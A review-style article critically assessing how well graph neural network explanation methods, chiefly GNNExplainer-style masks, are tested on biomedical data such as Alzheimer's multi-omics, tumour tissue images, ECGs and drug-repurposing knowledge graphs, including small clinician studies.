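Most tests of GNNExplainer-style masks on biomedical data involve a single modality. Of three detailed evaluations from 2026, only the one by Sadeghi and colleagues used several modalities: gene expression, DNA methylation and microRNA from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) used gene expression alone. *SpaCEy links spatial tissue patterns to clinical outcomes* (Rifaioglu, Ervin and colleagues, 2026) used only protein measurements from tissue images.

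### Four explanations of one Alzheimer's model

Sadeghi and colleagues trained MOGONET on 245 people and tested it on another 106, using 200 features from each of three modalities. They ranked all 600 features with SHAP, saliency, sensitivity analysis and graph masking. Sensitivity analysis multiplies a feature's standard deviation by the sum of the network weights attached to that feature. Graph masking works like GNNExplainer but covers the whole graph instead of one patient's computation graph. It took 100 optimization steps for each test patient.

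The top-30 gene lists only partly overlapped. SHAP and sensitivity analysis shared the most genes, including *OR7A5*. Saliency ranked genes such as *NPNT* and *SYTL1* highly, though they weren't prominent in the other lists. Graph masking gave high ranks to genes involved in membrane transport and cell signalling, such as *SLC25A18*.

The researchers compared the lists with known biology by testing whether each contained unusually many genes that share a pathway or a gene ontology term (a standard label for a gene's function or location in the cell). The table shows how many terms and pathways each method found, out of all those found by at least one method.

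| Method | Gene ontology terms, out of 18 | Pathways, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 10 | 7 |
| sensitivity analysis | 6 | 6 |
| graph masking | 2 | 6 |
| saliency | 2 | 0 |

The methods agreed even less on biology than the counts suggest. The gene ontology counts add up to 20 for 18 different terms, so almost every term came from only one method. SHAP and sensitivity analysis both identified G protein-coupled receptor signalling, which has established links to Alzheimer's disease. They shared at least four such pathways, which accounts for all the overlap in the pathway counts, so apparently neither of them found any of the six pathways from graph masking. Those six included bile secretion and gastric acid secretion, which are much less directly connected to the disease.

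SHAP did best on both counts, but these counts measure plausibility. Sensitivity analysis did not involve running the model on any patient's data, yet it found three times as many gene ontology terms as graph masking did, so a method can evidently retrieve known biology without explaining any individual prediction.

The statistical significance of the terms is also uncertain. The main text gives the cut-off as p ≤ 0.01, but the methods section calls it a false discovery rate, which corrects for testing many terms. Without that correction, some terms could have reached the cut-off by chance. Sadeghi and colleagues describe all 18 terms as related to Alzheimer's disease, even temperature homeostasis and endocrine system development, but published studies link the disease to a great many processes.

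The study also includes a permutation test, which compared the average importance score of each method's top 30 features with the averages of 1,000 random sets of 30. The top 30 averaged higher for all four methods, with the largest gap for saliency and the smallest for sensitivity analysis. But this result was guaranteed, because each method's scores determined its top 30. Even if the scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, the top 30 of 600 would average about 0.98, while a random 30 would average about 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A more useful control would be to run the enrichment analysis on random sets of 30 features and count how many terms they produce.

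The model combines three modalities, but the benchmark doesn't show which mattered most. The enrichment analysis covers only protein-coding genes, so a method gets no credit for finding an important microRNA.

### Planted gene signals

Higgins and colleagues began with small artificial networks of 8 to 12 genes and chose which genes determined the label. They planted four kinds of signal: a single decisive gene, a hub gene whose direct neighbours change more strongly than the hub, a pathway of five connected genes that change together, and a cascade of five genes whose change grows along a chain. They trained a separate three-layer GNN on each kind, and all four classified their test graphs perfectly. They then explained the predictions for 20 test graphs per signal and measured the share of total attribution that fell on the true genes.

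| Planted signal | GNNExplainer | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single gene | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| hub and neighbours | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| pathway | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| cascade | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

GNNExplainer gave the true genes a share of the total score close to what they would receive if every gene scored the same, which is 0.13 for the single gene and 0.42 for the pathway and the cascade. It still ranked a true gene first in 90% of the graphs with a single decisive gene, 95% of those with a cascade and all of those with a hub or pathway, but it left the other genes' scores high.

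The settings probably explain part of this gap. Higgins and colleagues ran PyG's GNNExplainer for 100 steps, which at the default learning rate keeps mask values between about 0.27 and 0.73. Even if every true gene reached 0.73 and every other gene fell to 0.27, the true genes' share would be 0.28 for the single gene and 0.66 for the pathway. Integrated Gradients has no such limit, because it can give an irrelevant gene a score of 0. Longer runs would show how much of the gap remains.

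Another reason, according to Higgins and colleagues, is that GNNExplainer looks for a subset that preserves the prediction, not for everything that contributes to it. In the pathway graphs, all five genes carry the same information, so a mask that keeps one or two of them can be correct by that criterion. For a biologist who wants the whole pathway, Integrated Gradients or relevance propagation would be a better choice.

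The researchers also report how often the top five genes included at least one true gene. This measure is nearly meaningless for the pathway and the cascade, because five genes picked at random from the 12 would include a true one 97% of the time.

Results for the single gene also depended heavily on the trained model. In a separate comparison of relevance propagation rules, the GNN for this task was only 80% accurate, and the same rule assigned 0.16 of its attribution to the true gene, down from 0.65. Small differences between methods in the table could easily change with another training run.

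### Known cancer genes in breast tumours

Higgins and colleagues then trained the same type of GNN to distinguish 1,109 breast tumour samples from 113 samples of normal tissue taken from beside a tumour. The graph was a protein interaction network with 100,000 links, and each node's feature was the expression of the corresponding gene. The model's accuracy on the validation set, averaged over the two classes, was 89.7%.

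The researchers chose four well-known cancer genes, *TP53*, *BRCA1*, *ESR1* and *MYC*, each of which interacts with hundreds of others. For each one, they divided the mean attribution of the gene and its direct neighbours by the mean attribution of all other genes. A ratio above 1 means attribution is higher, on average, in the cancer gene's neighbourhood than outside it. They also counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring genes were in the neighbourhood.

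| Cancer gene | Ratio, GNNExplainer | Ratio, Integrated Gradients | Top-50 genes expected by chance | Top-50 genes, GNNExplainer | Top-50 genes, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TP53* | 0.22 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 7 | 19 |
| *BRCA1* | 0.13 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 3 | 10 |
| *ESR1* | 0.27 | 10.7 | 2.3 | 5 | 11 |
| *MYC* | 0.20 | 11.2 | 5.3 | 9 | 24 |

GNNExplainer gave these neighbourhoods less than 0.3 times as much attribution as the rest of the network. Its scores rose with distance from *BRCA1*, from 0.005 one step away to 0.066 four steps away. But its 50 highest-scoring nodes included slightly more neighbours than expected by chance.

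Integrated Gradients looks much better because a minority of genes with very large scores raise its ratios. The researchers also computed the AUC, which here is the probability that a random gene from the neighbourhood scores higher than a random gene from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. Integrated Gradients had an AUC of 0.26 to 0.29 and GNNExplainer 0.35 to 0.36, so with both methods, genes in the neighbourhood tended to score lower than genes outside it. Only saliency was above chance, at 0.56 to 0.60.

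The scores for the four cancer genes suggest a problem with the comparison's input data. Integrated Gradients gave all four an average score of 0, although their neighbours scored highly. Higgins and colleagues liken this to the eye of a storm and treat it as a signature of disease-related hubs. Relevance propagation and GNNExplainer also gave *BRCA1* a score of 0, but saliency gave clearly positive scores to *TP53* and *ESR1*. Saliency is the only one of the four methods that doesn't depend on multiplying by the input value, so these results would be expected if the recorded expression of the four genes was 0 in every sample. That could happen if gene names weren't correctly matched with protein names.

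GNNExplainer's mean score was below 0.01 in all four neighbourhoods. A default run leaves mask values of about 0.27 or more, except where PyG sets them to exactly 0, as in the earlier example of a tumour that has lost a gene. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores, most genes in these neighbourhoods must have received a 0. The low ratios may therefore reflect missing values and software behaviour more than the genes the model relied on. Counting the genes with an input of 0 would show whether they do.

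Even with clean data, the ratio would measure plausibility. A GNN can tell a tumour from normal tissue without using the neighbours of *TP53*, and a faithful explanation of that GNN would fail the test. Higgins and colleagues didn't remove the highlighted genes from the breast cancer graphs to see whether the predictions changed, so their results can't show which explainer described the model best.

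The test also rewards methods that favour well-connected genes. Higgins and colleagues turned each method's attributions into a hub score, which compares the genes within two steps of a given gene with those further away. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between this score and the number of neighbours was 0.72. After they removed the linear effect of the number of neighbours, *BRCA1* fell from rank 900 to rank 2,037, though *ESR1* fell only from 20 to 27. A stronger test would compare the four cancer genes with other genes that have the same number of neighbours, and the researchers call for such controls.

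In another plausibility test, the method that did best around known cancer genes didn't produce an obviously cancer-related list. The 100 genes with the highest hub scores from Integrated Gradients were most strongly enriched for protein synthesis, which nearly all cells carry out. Saliency's top 100 were enriched for signalling between nerve cells, and GNNExplainer's showed little enrichment of any kind.

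A weighted combination of methods recovered cancer pathways, including ERBB2 (HER2) signalling. The best weights were 0.69 for Integrated Gradients, 0.31 for saliency and 0 for both GNNExplainer and relevance propagation. The combination moved *BRCA1* up from rank 900 to 72, but *MYC* fell from 27 to 54. However, the researchers had designed the hub score around the pattern they saw at four cancer genes, including these two, and then used the same genes to judge the combination. Testing it on other cancer genes in another dataset would be fairer.

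### Removing cells from tumour tissue

SpaCEy, a method by Rifaioglu and colleagues, analyses tissue images that record the levels of dozens of proteins in each cell. Each cell is a node in a graph, with edges to adjacent cells. The GNN predicts how long a patient will survive or whether the cancer will progress.

Its explainer is a modified GNNExplainer. The loss penalizes any difference between the masked and original outputs, so the mask gains nothing by making the prediction more extreme. To score a cell $v$, the researchers average the edge mask values around it:

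$$I(v)=\frac{1}{|E_k(v)|}\sum_{(j,l)\in E_k(v)} w_{jl}$$

where $E_k(v)$ is the set of edges within $k$ steps of the cell and $w_{jl}$ is the mask value of the edge between cells $j$ and $l$. Neighbouring cells share most of these edges and so get similar scores. The important cells therefore tend to form continuous regions even when the edge mask is patchy, which means that the shape of a region isn't evidence of a biological structure.

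The researchers tested the explanations on a breast cancer dataset of 720 images from 352 patients. They removed a percentage of the cells that the explainer rated important, along with their edges, and measured how much the model's output fell. They compared this fall with the effect of removing matched cells that the explainer rated unimportant.

| Cells removed | Fall in output, important cells | Fall in output, matched unimportant cells | Ratio |
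|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.007 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.018 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 0.082 | 0.028 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 0.103 | 0.046 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.155 | 0.091 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 0.218 | 0.129 | 1.7 |

Removing the important cells had the larger effect at every level. The model's output is the logarithm of a relative risk, so a fall of 0.103 means the predicted risk was about 10% lower. Removing the unimportant cells lowered it by about 4%. Removing the important cells also worsened the model's ranking of patients by survival more. Unlike agreement with known biology, these results are direct evidence that the highlighted cells influence the model.

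The controls could have been stricter. Removing cells that the explainer rated unimportant is a weaker comparison than removing random cells. Important cells also tend to lie together, so removing them leaves a hole in the tissue, while removing scattered cells thins it out. Removing a random patch with the same size and mix of cell types would control for both problems. When 50% or 80% of cells are removed, the remaining graph may also be too unlike the training images for the model's output to be meaningful, so the results for 5% to 20% are the most informative.

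### A planted immune signal and cropped images

Rifaioglu and colleagues also made 300 artificial tissue graphs, each with 220 to 320 cells, and planted a signal involving CD8 T cells, immune cells that can kill tumour cells. In the explanations of held-out graphs, CD8 cells inside the tumour had a mean importance of 0.047, compared with 0.016 for those in the surrounding tissue, a difference far too large to be chance.

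The explainer could distinguish cells of the same type by their location. But the comparison doesn't include the other cells inside the tumour. If they also scored about 0.047, the scores would have identified the tumour as a whole rather than the CD8 cells in it.

The paper also describes the labelling rule in two ways. According to the results section, the CD8 cells are inside the tumour in positive graphs and outside it in negative ones. According to the methods section, every graph has CD8 cells in both places, and the label depends on whether those inside the tumour form a compact cluster. Under the second rule, a correct explanation would have to show the clustering, so a high average score for all CD8 cells inside the tumour wouldn't be enough.

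In a third test, the researchers checked whether the results hold when the model receives only half of an image. They cut five crops from each breast cancer image, one from the centre and one from each corner. Across 1,578 usable crops, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with those for the full images, and 82% of the crops put the patient in the same third of the risk range as the full image did.

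The comparison between explanations used the proportions of each cell type among the important cells. The average correlation of these proportions between a crop and the same part of the full image was 0.83 to 0.97. This doesn't show that the explainer selected the same cells. If a tissue is 60% tumour cells, two random selections with no cells in common will both contain about 60% tumour cells, so their proportions will correlate strongly. The overlap between the selected cells would be a better measure, alongside the overlap between restarts of the explainer on the full image.

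### From a modest model to a biological claim

The lung cancer results show how much an explanation depends on the underlying model. SpaCEy predicted whether lung cancer would progress in 416 patients, with an average accuracy of 0.68 and an AUC of 0.62 over five rounds of cross-validation. This AUC means that a patient whose cancer progressed scored higher than one whose cancer didn't in only 62% of pairs. Two other GNN methods had AUCs of 0.57 and 0.52. The breast cancer model was better, correctly ordering 72% of comparable patient pairs by survival, compared with 62% for the best method that ignored cell positions.

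Among the important cells in the lung images, those from patients whose cancer progressed had more FOXP3 and CD163, which mark immune cells that can suppress the response to a tumour. Rifaioglu and colleagues note that this agrees with the original study of the dataset, but that study analysed the same patients, so the agreement isn't independent support.

The difference may also have little to do with the explainer. If patients whose cancer progressed have more FOXP3 throughout the tissue, almost any selection of cells will show it. For one finding, the researchers made the comparison needed to test this, between the important cells and all cells of the same type. In patients without progression, 49.9% of the important cytotoxic T cells touched a cancer cell, compared with 46.8% of all cytotoxic T cells. For helper T cells, the figures were 40.9% and 38.6%, so the explainer's selection added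 very little in either case.

A second breast cancer dataset, with 405 patients and a separately trained model, partly supported the earlier findings. In both datasets, the important cells of longer-surviving patients included more hormone receptor-positive cells, and those of shorter-surviving patients included more cells short of oxygen. The individual proteins mostly differed. Slug, Ki-67, CD3 and c-Myc stood out in shorter-surviving patients in the first dataset, and fibronectin, vimentin, beta-catenin and SMA in the second. Some of this difference was unavoidable because the two studies measured different sets of proteins.

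Rifaioglu and colleagues point out that the importance scores have no sign and that the highlighted features don't necessarily cause the outcome, and they advise caution in interpreting explanations of models with modest accuracy. The removal test doesn't overcome these limits for the lung findings, because they ran it only on the breast cancer model.

### Agreement with textbooks

In most of the 31 multimodal studies that Sadeghi and colleagues reviewed, researchers judged their explanations by comparing them qualitatively with prior knowledge. Only three used GNNExplainer. Two further studies from 2026 show how this check works and why it is easy to pass.

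Maurer, Hempel and colleagues (2026), in *xGNN4MI*, trained a GNN to locate heart attacks from only one modality, electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity from 12 angles called leads. They averaged GNNExplainer's scores over 535 correctly classified recordings. For damage to the front of the heart, leads V1 to V3 scored highest, and textbooks recommend V1 to V4. For damage to the lower wall, leads II, III and aVR scored highest, whereas textbooks recommend II, III and aVF.

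Maurer and colleagues suggest that aVR may have scored highly because changes in it can predict cardiogenic shock, a dangerous complication. That is possible, but the study they cite also found that such changes are infrequent and don't help predict a heart attack. If researchers can count both an expected lead and an unexpected one as support, the explanation can hardly fail the test. The test would be more demanding if they decided in advance which leads would count as wrong.

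Repeating the analysis on 425 recordings from another population produced similar patterns for both kinds of heart attack, which makes it less likely that the scores reflect a quirk of the first dataset. However, the model recognized only 32% of healthy people in the new population. Because the averages include only correct predictions, they don't explain why the model misclassified the rest, the cases where a cardiologist would most need an explanation.

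*Multimodal graph learning for chagas disease classification* (Carcedo-Rodríguez, Molino-Minero-Re and colleagues, 2026) combined four modalities to detect Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. The data came from 72 mice and included electrocardiograms, two kinds of heart ultrasound and an antibody test. Each of the 67 measurements was a node, and GNNExplainer scored the nodes. The researchers judged the scores by whether they fit what is known about the disease.

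The model separated infected from healthy mice perfectly when it used all four modalities. But conventional classifiers had already done so on the same mice in an earlier study when they had the antibody data. If the antibody test is enough, the heart measurements are redundant for this task, and a medically sensible ranking of them wouldn't show that the model needed them.

### Tests with clinicians

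The closest test of a mask-based explainer with medical experts involved predictions about drugs rather than individual patients. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes TxGNN, a GNN that predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease. Its input is a graph of medical knowledge with ten types of node, including genes, drugs and diseases. The explainer, GraphMask, gives each edge a score from 0 to 1, and the software shows the user high-scoring paths between the drug and the disease.

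Twelve experts (five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists) each judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, making 192 trials in total. With explanations, their accuracy rose by 46% and their confidence by 49%, but they took longer to decide. Eleven of the 12 found the predictions and explanations valuable. The evidence for the gain in accuracy is fairly weak (p = 0.044), and Huang and colleagues call the study a pilot.

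The design also makes it hard to tell whether the explanations improved the experts' judgment or only their trust. Twelve of the 16 predictions were correct, so an expert who accepted them all would have been right 75% of the time. Without explanations, eight of the 12 experts were unwilling to rely on the predictions. Any explanation that persuaded them to accept more predictions would have raised their accuracy, even if it had nothing to do with the model. The experts' accuracy on the four wrong predictions would show whether the explanations also helped them reject mistakes.

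There is better evidence that the highlighted edges influenced TxGNN. Its average precision was 0.890 with the full graph, 0.886 with only the edges that scored above 0.5 (about 15% of the total), and 0.628 with only the other 85%. The researchers also compared TxGNN's drug suggestions with the records of 1.27 million patients, but that tested the predictions, not the explanations.

The nearest study on patient data is by Tekkesinoglu and Pudas, who showed explanations of their Alzheimer's model to 11 experts in Sweden. The explanations were the removal-based ones described earlier, not learned masks. Each expert diagnosed five patients, then saw the model's prediction and explanation. The experts accepted both in 71% of responses, accepted the prediction but not the explanation in 14%, and rejected the prediction in 15%.

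All five predictions were correct, so the study couldn't test whether the explanations expose errors. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas acknowledge that an explanation of a wrong prediction might look just as reasonable. The experts' trust in the system varied widely, with a median of 5 out of 10.

The experts were more confident that they understood the model, with a median rating of 8. They correctly guessed its predictions for five new patients in 35 of 55 cases (64%). Before seeing the model's output, they had diagnosed the first five patients correctly in 43 of 55 cases. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the patients were different, but the experts clearly couldn't predict the model as well as their ratings suggested. Some also expected brain imaging to support a prediction when the imaging had counted against it.

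As of December 2026, no published study appears to have had clinicians use GNNExplainer-style masks of multimodal patient data to make decisions. There also appears to be no prospective study, in which researchers fix the model and explainer in advance and then follow new patients. All the patient studies described here used existing data. It is therefore unknown whether these masks help doctors notice a model's mistakes or improve care.

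Researchers also lack a common standard for such tests. Allemailem and colleagues reviewed explanation methods for biological graphs and set three requirements: a method should account for the different types of node and edge, follow chains of several relations, and agree with evidence the model didn't have during training. They found no method that consistently met all three, and no biomedical benchmark that tests predictions and explanations together on such graphs.

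### Separate masks for each modality

No study seems to have tested whether separate modality masks correctly show how much a model relies on each kind of data. Such a test would need a model with a known dependence on each modality, or would at least have to compare the masks with the effect of removing each modality from the trained model. Sadeghi and colleagues had a suitable three-branch model, but they compared features rather than modalities.

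*KG-bench*, a 2026 benchmark for drug repurposing, ran GNNExplainer on drug-disease pairs in a knowledge graph and measured the average importance of each type of node, once with only the direct neighbours and once with everything within two steps. It calculated 95% confidence intervals by resampling the pairs 1,000 times. For example, if genes had an average importance of 0.40 (interval 0.38 to 0.42) and diseases had 0.30 (0.28 to 0.32), the difference would be unlikely to depend on which pairs were chosen.

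The intervals don't account for variation between restarts, because resampling reuses the same masks. They also can't reveal an error that affects every mask, such as a poor baseline.
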